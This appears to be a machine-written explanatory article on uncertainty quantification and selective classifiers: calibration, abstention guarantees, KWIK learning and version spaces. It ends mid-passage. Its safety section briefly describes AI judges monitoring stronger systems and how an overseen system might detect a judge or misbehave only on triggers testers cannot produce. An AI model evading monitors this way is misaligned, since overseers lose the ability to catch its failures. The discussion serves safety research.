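# Uncertainty that is high wherever a neural network is wrong: what can be proved, certified and measured

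## What it means to be uncertain wherever one is wrong

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers fit it to labelled examples and then use it on unlabelled inputs, some of which it gets wrong. Most classifiers also attach a confidence score to each prediction, and the dangerous errors are the ones with a high score. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that people may accept a wrong answer at 95% confidence without question, while high uncertainty gives them a chance to step in before acting on the answer.

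CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the natural remedy is to build systems that "know what they don't know". A chatbot could show a confidence score beside each answer, and a driverless car could sound an alarm in a scene it cannot handle. The system would then help where it works well and do no harm elsewhere. Specialists call this problem uncertainty quantification, and CSET says it is still open.

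In the strict sense, being uncertain wherever one is wrong means that a network has high uncertainty on every input where it is wrong. Most published results support a weaker claim, that uncertainty tends to be higher where the network is wrong. This still leaves a few errors that a user cannot distinguish from correct answers. Whether any network meets the strict requirement can be stated as a mathematical question, and the way it is stated determines much of what would count as an answer.

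### From a prediction to a decision to abstain

Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier returns on input $x$. The last layer of the network computes one number $z_j$ for each label, and a function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{e^{z_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

Given the numbers 4, 2 and 0 for three labels, softmax returns about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The classifier returns the label with the largest value and uses that value, 0.867, as its confidence. The formula makes the values add up to one, but it doesn't ensure that answers with confidence 0.867 are right 86.7% of the time.

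An uncertainty score $u(x)$ is any number computed for an input $x$ that should be larger when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives two that need only the softmax values. The simpler is one minus the confidence, which is 0.133 in the example. The other is entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, which takes all the labels into account. With natural logarithms, it is 0.44 in the example, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely labels.

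The designer turns a score into a decision by fixing a threshold $t$. The model answers when $u(x) < t$ and otherwise abstains, returning "don't know" or passing the input to a human. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call a classifier of this kind a selective classifier and trace the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. A selective classifier's coverage is the share of ordinary inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A wrong answer with $u(x) < t$ is a confident error.

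### The property

A model has the no-confident-error property on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$f(x) \neq y(x) \;\Rightarrow\; u(x) \ge t \qquad \text{for every } x \in S,$$

where $y(x)$ is the true label, and if it also answers often enough on the distribution $D$ of ordinary inputs:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,u(x) < t\,\right] \ge c.$$

The model is right or has uncertainty above the threshold on every input in $S$, and its coverage on ordinary inputs is at least $c$.

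The definition needs the coverage clause, because a model that abstains on every input satisfies the rest. Another example is a lookup table that stores its training examples with their labels, answers when an input exactly matches one of them, and otherwise abstains. If the stored labels are right, it never makes a confident error, but its coverage on new photographs is close to zero. The hard part is therefore answering new inputs, and a positive result means little unless we know its coverage $c$.

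Tran and Aygun (2026), in *WisdomNet*, report that a classifier with 0% misclassification is possible. They add a neuron whose output indicates whether the network can classify the input correctly. If it cannot, the network rejects the input or defers to an expert. They evaluated the design on several data sets. To interpret this result, readers need to know the coverage and the inputs over which the 0% rate holds. Zero misclassifications on a finite test set do not rule out a misclassification on the next input.

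The choice of $S$ changes the claim more than anything else in the definition. Anyone can check the property by counting if $S$ is a particular test set, but counting gives only a bound if $S$ is everything that the distribution $D$ produces. For example, a model that answers 10,000 fresh inputs without a mistake has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate below about 0.03%, which still allows up to about 300 confident errors in a million answers.

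The problem is harder when someone chooses inputs to make the model err. Such inputs, called adversarial examples, are often ordinary ones altered too slightly for anyone to notice. $S$ is then a ball, meaning all inputs within some distance $\epsilon$ of a known one. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, states the property for this case. A model satisfies it on an input $x$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, on every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, either returns the right label or rejects. In one of Tramèr's examples with small colour images, $\epsilon$ is 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most eight of its 255 steps. Requiring a correct answer on the unaltered input serves the same purpose as the coverage clause, and Tramèr includes it to rule out models that reject everything.

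Tramèr's error measure puts a worst case inside an average: the worst outcome over each ball, averaged over the inputs at the centres. A value of 10% means that for 90% of inputs the property holds across the whole ball, while for the rest the model gets the original wrong, rejects it, or makes a confident error somewhere nearby. (Computing cost aside, Tramèr proves, reaching a given value is no easier than classifying everything correctly in balls of half the radius.)

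The largest possible $S$ is the set of all inputs the network accepts. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. Tests can cover only a negligible fraction of them, so only a proof could establish the property for the whole set. Nearly all of these images look like television static, and it is unclear what would make a label for static wrong.

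A result for a large set also holds for any smaller set inside it, but a result for the smaller set need not hold for the larger one. Adversarial examples may have almost no probability under $D$, so a model can make no errors on ordinary inputs and still be confidently wrong at a point very close to each of them.

### Calibration, ranking and selective risk

Calibration is the property that people most easily confuse with being uncertain wherever one is wrong. Rabanser and Papernot call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value of $q$, a fraction $q$ of its predictions is right among the inputs on which its confidence is $q$.

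A model that is right on 90 of 100 inputs and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its errors from its correct answers. If the uncertainty score is one minus the confidence, every input scores 0.1. If the model abstains whenever the score reaches a threshold, it answers all 100 inputs, including the ten it gets wrong, when the threshold is above 0.1, and abstains on all of them otherwise.

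*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point about a model that always predicts the base rate, and uses a decomposition of the Brier score to identify what such a model lacks. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which here is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It equals a calibration error, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are overall, minus a term for how well the model separates likely cases from unlikely ones. For the model above, that is 0 + 0.09 − 0 = 0.09.

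Another model with the same ten errors attaches confidence 1 to 80 inputs, all of them right, and 0.5 to the other 20, half of them right. It is also perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0 + 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, and with a threshold of 0.3 it abstains on only those 20 inputs and makes no confident error, at 80% coverage. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy and calibration while only one of them is uncertain wherever it is wrong. A model can also have this property without being calibrated. If it attached 0.51 to each right answer and 0.50 to each wrong one, its scores would be poor probabilities, but a threshold between the two would separate every error from every right answer.

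Recalibrating a model after training does little to make it uncertain wherever it is wrong. Many recalibration procedures pass the scores through an increasing function. Rabanser and Papernot point out that such a function preserves the order of the scores, so the model accepts the same inputs at a given coverage. Temperature scaling, which divides the numbers $z_j$ by a constant before the softmax, can reorder some inputs. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, it improved calibration but left the distance from ideal selection largely unchanged.

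Calibration constrains only an average over the inputs that share a score. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) note that even a classifier with perfect calibration and the best possible accuracy can have scores far from the true probabilities for individual inputs. They call the error that calibration misses the grouping loss, and they found it in modern vision and language networks, notably on data that had shifted from the training data.

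*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) plots the confidence of right and wrong AI answers separately. On some data sets the two distributions overlap heavily, so confidence gives a human little help in deciding which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates how many valid answers can be lost because of such overlap. In its example, which uses a well-calibrated signal, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them valid, at most 37 valid ones would remain, along with about two errors.

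A score that ranks errors as less trustworthy than right answers comes closer to what the property demands. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports such a ranking by entropy, for an image classifier that makes 708 errors on 10,000 test images:

| Images accepted, most trusted first | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.16% |
| 7,000 | 43 | 0.61% |
| 8,000 | 98 | 1.2% |
| 9,000 | 281 | 3.1% |
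| 10,000 | 708 | 7.08% |

Ranking by entropy puts 700 of the 708 errors in the less trusted half, which is good by most standards, but leaves eight in the more trusted half. A perfect ordering, the benchmark Rabanser and Papernot use, would accept every right answer before any wrong one, so it would admit no error until coverage passed 92.92%. To exclude all eight errors, the designer would have to tighten the threshold past the most trusted one, wherever that lies, and a new error could still rank higher.

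A single confident error is enough to break the property, yet it barely changes a summary figure such as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error looks more uncertain than a randomly chosen right answer. Suppose a model makes 708 errors, 707 of them with less confidence than any of its right answers and one with more confidence than all of them. Its AUROC would be 0.9986, but any confidence threshold that let the model answer at all would also let it make that one error.

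Selective risk is the easiest quantity to guarantee, and it is an average by definition. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare several goals: minimising risk with a fixed penalty for each abstention, maximising coverage under a cap on selective risk, and minimising selective risk at a required coverage. They prove that all of these lead to the same rule, which computes the conditional risk of each input (the probability of a wrong answer there, if all mistakes count equally) and abstains where it exceeds a threshold. At the threshold itself, the rule may choose at random whether to answer. With a threshold of 2%, the optimal rule answers an input that has a 1% chance of error, so it permits some confident errors, which is reasonable when the goal is to control an average.

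*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an algorithm that takes a trained network and guarantees, with high confidence, a selective risk below a chosen target. *ShiftGuard* illustrates this kind of control. With a target of 5%, a score that combines three signals accepted 8,061 images, of which 178 were confident errors, an observed risk of 2.21%. The classifier would have met a 10% target on this sample without rejecting any images, since it errs on 7.08% of them when it answers every time.

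The average property matches the strict one only when the selective risk is exactly zero, and even then the two can differ on a set of inputs that has probability zero under $D$. If $D$ changes, the average property is no longer guaranteed either. Rabanser and Papernot corrupted test images with increasing severity and found that accuracy at each coverage fell further below the ideal, with selective classifiers becoming "over-confidently wrong".

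### Flagging every error, and flagging only errors

The property as defined is one-sided, because the model must flag every error but may also flag some correct answers. The two-sided version requires that $u(x) \ge t$ exactly when $f(x) \neq y(x)$. In a task with two labels, achieving this is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier, because returning $f(x)$ when $u(x) < t$ and the opposite label otherwise would give the correct answer on every input in $S$.

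With ten labels, flagging an answer as wrong no longer identifies the correct one, because nine others remain. It would still be odd for a system to contain perfect information about when its answer is wrong and keep giving that answer.

The one-sided property does not collapse in the same way because it allows false alarms. In the example above, the model that abstains on 20 inputs is right on ten of them. If the task has two labels, flipping all 20 answers makes the ten right answers wrong and the ten wrong answers right, so accuracy stays at 90 out of 100.

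On ordinary inputs inside $S$, a model with the property answers only where it is right, so its coverage cannot exceed its accuracy. The two-sided version is the special case in which coverage equals accuracy. For the classifier in *ShiftGuard*, the limit would be 92.92%. The practical value of a proof depends on how far below this limit the model's coverage has to fall, since most users would be glad of a proof at 80% coverage but would have no use for one at 2%.

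### Ignorance, noise and inputs without an answer

More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. Valdenegro-Toro's example of aleatoric uncertainty is measuring a table with a ruler. The readings differ a little each time, and taking more of them doesn't make each one less noisy. The example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on pictures of 100 dogs and one cat. It does reasonably well on dogs but fails on many cats, and more pictures of cats would help.

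A confidence score alone does not show whether the uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome or from the model's ignorance. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns a coin a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, or the model may be averaging over two coins with opposite biases that it cannot tell apart. Learning to distinguish the biased coins would sharpen the model's predictions for them, but 50% is already the right prediction for a fair coin.

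The no-confident-error property requires a high uncertainty score wherever the network is wrong, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Uncertainty from ignorance is harder to cover, because the score has to rise in regions where training supplied little or no evidence. Valdenegro-Toro shows the difficulty with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the training process draws from. A network trained on handwritten digits classifies every picture of clothing as a digit, and for some of these pictures the entropy is very low.

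Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, and that the same variability may count as either, depending on the class of models and the features chosen. For example, uncertainty caused by blur in a photograph is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric, if the classifier sees only that photograph, but epistemic if it can request another.

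Label noise is a deeper problem for the definition, which assumes a true label $y(x)$. Annotators disagree, and some recorded labels are mistakes. Suppose that every recorded label in a task has a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever the input. Then the recorded label may contradict even an ideal predictor on any input. Measured against the recorded labels, the property therefore fails at every coverage above zero once the sample is large enough. Rabanser and Papernot count this as Bayes noise, the part of a selective classifier's shortfall that no better model can remove.

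One option is to define $y(x)$ as the most probable label, so that a model is wrong only where it differs from an ideal predictor. Another is to restrict $S$ to inputs whose label nobody disputes. For example, the organisers of a contest to attack classifiers that tell birds from bicycles admitted only pictures on which human judges agreed. This restriction keeps the property meaningful, but the property then doesn't cover inputs outside $S$.

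The definition of an error also has to cover inputs that are irrelevant to the task. When a digit classifier receives a picture of a shoe, every label on its list is wrong, so it seems fair to count any answer as an error and to require abstention. The property then includes detecting irrelevant inputs. It is harder to define an error for inputs that fall between two classes. If someone morphs a handwritten 3 into an 8 in a thousand small steps, the true label changes somewhere along the way, but no fact determines at which step. Anyone proving a result "for all inputs" has to state what they assume about such cases, and the theorem depends on that assumption.

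### Why safety researchers want it

In many applications a low average error rate is enough, because each mistake does little harm and someone can correct it. Safety researchers worry about settings where a single wrong prediction could be catastrophic and where the inputs may look nothing like the training data. In those settings, the delay caused by abstaining may be much less harmful than a confident error.

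Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, applied the idea to reward models. A reward model is a network that learns from human feedback to score behaviour, and its scores are used to train an AI agent. They thought the reward model's uncertainty could be used to find the situations in which human feedback would be most informative, and to decide when the agent should defer to a human or fall back on cautious behaviour. Confident errors are especially harmful here because training steers the agent towards whatever the reward model overrates. Leike and colleagues judged that the techniques available in 2018 could not reliably handle out-of-distribution situations.

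*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) focuses on human monitors, who need to know when to trust a system and when to override it, and who may defer too much if they cannot tell. It calls for models that can assess their "domain of competence", the set of inputs they are able to handle. It proposes better calibration as the means, and identifies data unlike the training data as the greater challenge. Calibration does not quite meet this aim, because assessing a domain of competence requires judging individual inputs. A model that is right on 90% of inputs and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to all of them would pass a calibration test without showing which inputs it can handle.

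The fullest recent case is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). They argue that careful review of every action by a powerful AI system will be too expensive, so a cheaper AI judge must do most of the reviewing, both in training and as a monitor afterwards. They expect the limited supply of careful review to prevent harm in the average case, but it may miss rare failures. The judge will often be weaker than the system it oversees, so it must recognise cases it cannot judge reliably and pass them to stronger oversight.

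For this purpose Shah and colleagues ask for well-calibrated uncertainty. They note that training a model on the target distribution with a suitable loss produces calibration without extra work, but that judges built from general-purpose language models don't get this benefit. Yet their own monitoring plan calls for something closer to the one-sided property. They describe a cascade in which a cheap filter flags nearly everything suspicious, along with many false alarms, and sends what it flags to more precise and more expensive checks. A harmful action that the filter confidently clears never reaches those checks. If the filter had the no-confident-error property on the actions it receives, it would never confidently clear a harmful one, and its coverage would determine how much the later stages cost to run.

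The set $S$ is hard to cover here. Judges have to be most reliable in unfamiliar situations, because the system under review has already learned to behave well in common ones. That system may also detect the judge and adapt to it, so the inputs are chosen by an adversary. In an extreme case, it might misbehave only when it sees something testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number, and no amount of sampling would reveal the failure. The true label is also in doubt. Shah and colleagues measure the judge against the most reliable oversight signal available, and they expect more powerful systems to bring more questions on which the human overseers are themselves unsure.

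## Learners that are proved never to answer wrongly

A learner can be proved to have the no-confident-error property on every possible input, and the proof is short. It makes the strong assumption that the true labelling rule belongs to a collection of candidate rules chosen before training. Learning theorists call each candidate a hypothesis and the collection a hypothesis class. The class may be finite or infinite, and the set of all straight lines that divide a plane in two is an infinite example. If the class contains the true rule and the training labels contain no mistakes, a learner cannot be wrong if it answers only when all the hypotheses that fit the training data agree on the label, but getting such a learner to answer often is difficult.

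### Reliable learning

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied programs that can output "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces outputs "yes" only on inputs that fit the concept and "no" only on inputs that don't. A program that always outputs "I don't know" is reliable, so they also require usefulness. The user picks two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training examples, the program must abstain on less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. Chance therefore affects only how often the program answers, since any answer it gives must be right, even on unusual inputs.

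Rivest and Sloan's example is a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a taxpayer's dependent, which combines support, income, age, family relation and college attendance. Learning such formulas from labelled examples alone is probably intractable in general, so they have a teacher break the rule into lessons. Each lesson covers a simple combination of features and earlier lessons, such as "my child or my parent", with few enough candidates that the learner can check them all.

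The learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples instead of picking one. In later lessons it uses only examples on which all the candidates from each earlier lesson agree. The true formula is always among the candidates, so any answer they all agree on must be right. The finished program abstains when the candidates for some lesson disagree, as they might for a great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents, grandparents and so on have all died. Such cases are too rare to make the program much less useful, but a learner that picked a single candidate might misclassify them.

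### Knows what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, dropped the assumption that inputs come from a fixed distribution. They had reinforcement learning in mind, where an agent's own actions affect which inputs it meets next. In their model, known as KWIK, an adversary may choose both the true hypothesis and every input. In each round the learner either answers or outputs "don't know", and it sees the true label only after a "don't know". A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the number of "don't know" outputs must stay below a bound. (For noisy problems, the model tolerates small numerical errors and a small probability of failure.)

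The enumeration algorithm meets these conditions for any finite class when the labels have no noise. It maintains the version space, the set of hypotheses that agree with every label seen so far. For each new input, it computes the prediction of every hypothesis in the version space. If the predictions are all the same, it returns that prediction. Otherwise it outputs "don't know", receives the label, and deletes the hypotheses that predicted a different one.

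Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar. One patron is an instigator, who starts a fight whenever present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight, without knowing who plays which part. With three patrons A, B and C there are six hypotheses, one for each ordered pair of instigator and peacemaker. Suppose the truth is AB, meaning that A is the instigator and B the peacemaker. A run could go as follows:

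| Round | Group present | Predictions in the version space | Output | Version space afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | AB, CB: fight; AC, BA, BC, CA: no fight | Don't know (label: fight) | AB, CB |
| 2 | A, B | AB, CB: no fight | No fight | AB, CB |
| 3 | B, C | AB, CB: no fight | No fight | AB, CB |
| 4 | A | AB: fight; CB: no fight | Don't know (label: fight) | AB |
| 5 | C | AB: no fight | No fight | AB |

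In rounds 2 and 3 the algorithm gives correct answers about groups it has never seen, although it has not yet identified the instigator. All the remaining possibilities give the same answer for those groups.

The algorithm outputs "don't know" at most $|H|-1$ times, where $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses. It does so only when two hypotheses in the version space disagree, and the label then contradicts at least one of them, so each "don't know" removes at least one hypothesis. Labels never remove the true hypothesis, so at most $|H|-1$ hypotheses can be removed. The algorithm's answers are always correct because the true hypothesis stays in the version space, so any unanimous prediction matches it.

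With three patrons, the algorithm can abstain at most five times, and in the run above it abstained twice. With 20 patrons there are 380 hypotheses, so it abstains at most 379 times, whereas a learner that memorised the outcome for each group could abstain about a million times.

### What a few mistakes buy

The bound can be very large for large classes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) considers a class in which each hypothesis labels a different $n$-bit string as the only positive one. A learner that must never be wrong has to output "don't know" on every new string until the positive one appears, which can take up to $2^n-1$ abstentions, or 1,048,575 for 20-bit strings. A learner that may be wrong once never needs to abstain, because it can answer "negative" until it meets the positive string.

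Sayedi and colleagues generalise this to any finite class with two labels, in a version of the model where the learner sees the label after every round. Suppose the learner may make one mistake. On each input, it counts the hypotheses in the version space that predict the minority label. If there are at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ of them, it abstains, and it can then delete at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ hypotheses whichever label is right. This can happen at most $\sqrt{|H|}$ times. If fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ predict the minority label, it answers with the majority label. If that answer is wrong, only the minority hypotheses remain, and the learner can switch to the enumeration algorithm, which abstains fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ more times. The learner therefore abstains at most $2\sqrt{|H|}$ times.

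With $k$ mistakes allowed, the same idea guarantees at most $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ abstentions. For a class of a million hypotheses, the guaranteed maximum falls from 999,999 with no mistakes to 2,000 with one, 300 with two and 60 with five. With 20 mistakes allowed, the learner never needs to abstain. It can always follow the majority, since each mistake at least halves the version space.

This tradeoff is good if a mistake is about as bad as a few hundred abstentions. It doesn't help where one confident error would be catastrophic, and the bound allows the mistake to come late in the run, after a long record of correct answers.

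### The batch version and why nothing beats it

Most classifiers train once on a random sample and receive no labels afterwards. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adapted the idea to this setting with their consistent selective strategy. The learner takes any hypothesis from the version space left by the training data, and answers only on inputs where the entire version space agrees. It never errs, because the true hypothesis is in the version space. This holds on every input, including one that an adversary picks or one unlike anything in training, though a change in the inputs can lower the coverage.

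El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other learner that is certain to make no errors can answer on more inputs. Suppose that a rival, trained on the same sample, answers on some input $x_0$ where hypotheses in the version space disagree. Then some hypothesis $h_2$ fits the training data but gives $x_0$ a different label from the rival's. Suppose also that $h_2$ is the truth, and that the input distribution puts a little probability on $x_0$ and the rest on the training points. With positive probability, the training sample would be the same, and the rival would give the same answer on $x_0$, which would now be wrong. The rival is therefore not certain to make no errors.

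The theorem covers only learners that are error-free with certainty. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) notes that a learner that is error-free only with high probability might abstain less.

How often does the strategy answer? For a finite class and $m$ training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the coverage is at least

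$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\,\min\{|H|, |X|\} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $|X|$ is the number of possible inputs. In the bar with 20 patrons, 10,000 random examples guarantee a coverage of about 97.3% with 95% confidence. An ordinary learner that picks any hypothesis consistent with the same examples, and always answers, has an error rate below about 0.09% with the same confidence.

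The abstention rate of a learner that never answers wrongly, 2.7%, is higher than the ordinary error rate, 0.09%, because the bound on abstention grows with the number of hypotheses, while the bound on ordinary error grows only with its logarithm. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some classes and distributions the abstention bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

The learner can carry out this strategy without listing the version space. It adds the new input to the training set with a positive label and looks for a hypothesis that fits everything, then repeats the search with a negative label. If both searches succeed, hypotheses in the version space give the input different labels, so the learner abstains. For linear classifiers, this takes two standard computations per input. The resulting uncertainty score has only two values, and the learner gets it without thresholding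 a graded confidence score, which El-Yaniv and Wiener describe as the usual heuristic.

### A threshold on a line and points on a circle

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label is positive at or above an unknown threshold. The class contains every possible threshold, so it is infinite. If the training inputs 0.12, 0.31 and 0.48 are negative and 0.77 is positive, the threshold lies above 0.48 and no higher than 0.77. The learner answers "negative" up to 0.48 and "positive" from 0.77, and abstains in between.

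The size of the gap is easy to work out when the $n$ training inputs are spread uniformly. Let $\theta$ be the true threshold. The distance from $\theta$ up to the nearest training input exceeds $t$ only if all $n$ inputs miss an interval of length $t$, which has probability $(1-t)^n$. Integrating this from 0 to $1-\theta$ gives the average distance, which is just under $1/(n+1)$ unless $\theta$ is very close to an end. The same holds below $\theta$, so the average gap is about

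$$\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{2}{n+1}.$$

The learner abstains on about 2% of inputs after 99 examples and on about 0.2% after 999. It has the no-confident-error property on the whole interval, and its coverage approaches 100%.

The example also shows that weakening the guarantee gains little for thresholds. If the learner answers "negative" in the lowest 5% of the gap and "positive" in the highest 5%, it abstains 10% less. But in a large sample the true threshold is about equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, so there is a 10% chance that the learner now makes some confident errors.

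For straight lines in a plane, by contrast, coverage can be zero however many examples the learner sees. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the true line misses the circle, so every label is negative. For any new point on the circle, some line cuts off a tiny arc that contains the new point and none of the training points. That line fits all the training data but labels the new point positive, while the true line labels it negative. Because the version space contains both lines, the learner must abstain on every unseen point, even though always answering "negative" would be right on every input.

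El-Yaniv and Wiener prove the result with both labels present. They place the positive points on one arc and the negative points on another, with the arcs curving towards each other and a line between them. The region that all consistent lines label positive is a polygon whose corners are training points. Since the positive arc bulges outwards between these corners, it meets the polygon only at the training points.

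Lines in a plane are easy to learn by ordinary standards. A classical bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener cite implies that, with 95% confidence, any line consistent with 10,000 examples has an error rate below 0.7%. The examples show that nearly all of the line's answers are right, but they do not establish any answer on a new point with certainty.

The distribution of the inputs matters as much as the class. If the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians in $d$ dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage approaches 100%, with an abstention rate of at most a constant times $(\log m)^{d^2}/m$ for a fixed $\delta$. This is reassuring in two or three dimensions, but in ten the numerator is $(\log m)^{100}$, which with natural logarithms stays larger than $m$ until $m$ reaches about $10^{281}$. The actual abstention rate may be far lower than the bound, but the theorem guarantees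 no useful coverage in ten dimensions for any realistic $m$.

### The star number

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) defines the star number, which distinguishes thresholds from lines. The star number of a class is the largest $s$ for which there are inputs $x_1,\dots,x_s$ and hypotheses $h_0,h_1,\dots,h_s$ such that, for each $i$ from 1 to $s$, $h_i$ disagrees with $h_0$ on $x_i$ and agrees with it on the other inputs in the list. If there is no largest $s$, the star number is infinite. Roughly, it measures how many inputs can each be the only exception to the same rule.

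Thresholds have star number 2. Only the nearest input on each side of the threshold can change its label alone, because moving the threshold past a more distant input also changes the labels of the inputs in between. For points on the circle, $h_0$ can be a line that makes every point negative, and each $h_i$ can be a line that separates one point from the rest. This works for any number of points, so lines in a plane have an infinite star number, as do flat separators in any higher dimension. Intervals, which label the inputs between two numbers positive, also have an infinite star number, because a very short interval can contain any one input and exclude the rest.

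A large star number forces the learner to abstain often under some distributions. Suppose the true hypothesis is $h_0$ and inputs come uniformly from the $s$ points in the definition. After $m$ examples, at least $s-m$ points remain unseen. For each unseen $x_i$, the hypothesis $h_i$ still fits all the data and disagrees with the truth about $x_i$, so the learner must abstain on it. Its abstention rate is therefore at least $1-m/s$. With a star number of a million and 10,000 examples, it abstains on at least 99% of inputs.

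A small star number makes abstention rare for every distribution. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the abstention rate is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(s + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

These results show that a useful guarantee requires ruling out small exceptions before looking at the data. For intervals within $[0,1]$ that are at least $w$ wide, Hanneke and Yang find a star number between $\lfloor 2/w\rfloor$ and $\lfloor 2/w\rfloor+2$. If the positive region is at least 0.01 wide, the star number is about 200, and the number of examples needed to bring the abstention rate down to a few percent is a few thousand times the constant. Without a minimum width, no number of examples guarantees any coverage.

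### When the truth is outside the class

The no-error proof depends on the true hypothesis staying in the version space, and one wrong label is enough to remove it. In the example with training inputs 0.12, 0.31, 0.48 and 0.77, suppose the true threshold is 0.6 and someone mislabels 0.48 as positive. The data still fit a threshold, now between 0.31 and 0.48. The learner therefore answers "positive" on everything from 0.48 upwards and is confidently wrong between 0.48 and 0.6, which is 12% of all inputs.

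A learner whose class lacks the true rule can also answer wrongly without warning. Suppose the labels are positive only between 0.6 and 0.9, while the class contains only thresholds. The four training points have the same labels as before, so the learner answers "positive" at 0.95 and is wrong across the top tenth of the interval. A sample of 20 uniform inputs has a 12% chance of containing none above 0.9. If the sample includes a negative input above a positive one, no threshold fits the data, the version space is empty, and the learner can report that the assumption has failed.

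Li and colleagues left the case of a wrong class as an open problem. They do treat noise, but with a different guarantee. In their simplest example, the learner has to predict the probability that a biased coin lands heads. It abstains until it has seen enough tosses and then reports the observed frequency. Their bound requires about 738 tosses for this estimate to be within 0.05 of the true probability with 95% confidence. After that, the learner estimates the probability accurately, but it still cannot predict individual tosses without error.

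For classification, *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) measures a learner's answers against the best hypothesis in the class, the one with the lowest error rate, instead of against the truth. The learner keeps every hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest found, and answers only where they all agree. Under certain conditions on the noise and the class, its answers match those of the best hypothesis with high probability, and its abstention rate shrinks as the sample grows. But where the best hypothesis is wrong, the learner can also answer wrongly instead of abstaining.

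The learner also needs to keep a great many hypotheses. In the version that Balsubramani gives, the permitted excess in training error is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\left(d\ln(2me/d) + \ln(8/\delta)\right)}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. Lines in a plane have $d=3$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the learner has to keep every line whose training error is within 33 percentage points of the lowest. A million examples reduce this to about 4 points.

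Choosing a larger hypothesis class reduces the risk that the class is wrong, but the functions in the version space then disagree more often. Modern neural networks are an extreme case. A large image classifier can usually fit its training set even after researchers replace the labels with random ones, so it could also fit the training set plus one new photograph, whichever label the photograph had. Both attempts in El-Yaniv and Wiener's test would succeed, and the learner would abstain on practically every new photograph, like the lookup table that answers only on its training examples.

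Their optimality theorem implies that if the only assumption is that some setting of the network's weights gives the right labels, no learner that is certain to avoid errors can do better than the lookup table. Real networks do well on new photographs because training favours some of the hypotheses that fit the data over others. This preference often leads to correct labels, but the no-error proof cannot use it because the proof counts every hypothesis that fits. Bayesian neural networks express the preference as a probability for each hypothesis, and replace unanimity with a vote weighted by those probabilities.

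### Guarantees that hold only on average

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. It needs no hypothesis class and works with any model, including a neural network. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) illustrate the method with the example of a doctor who wants to predict how far a patient's blood pressure will fall after treatment with a drug.

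In the version called split conformal prediction, the doctor fits a model to half of the past patients and measures its errors on the other half. Suppose the second half contains 99 patients and the doctor wants 95% reliability. The doctor takes the 95th smallest of the 99 errors, say 6 mmHg. The prediction for a new patient is the model's estimate plus or minus 6 mmHg.

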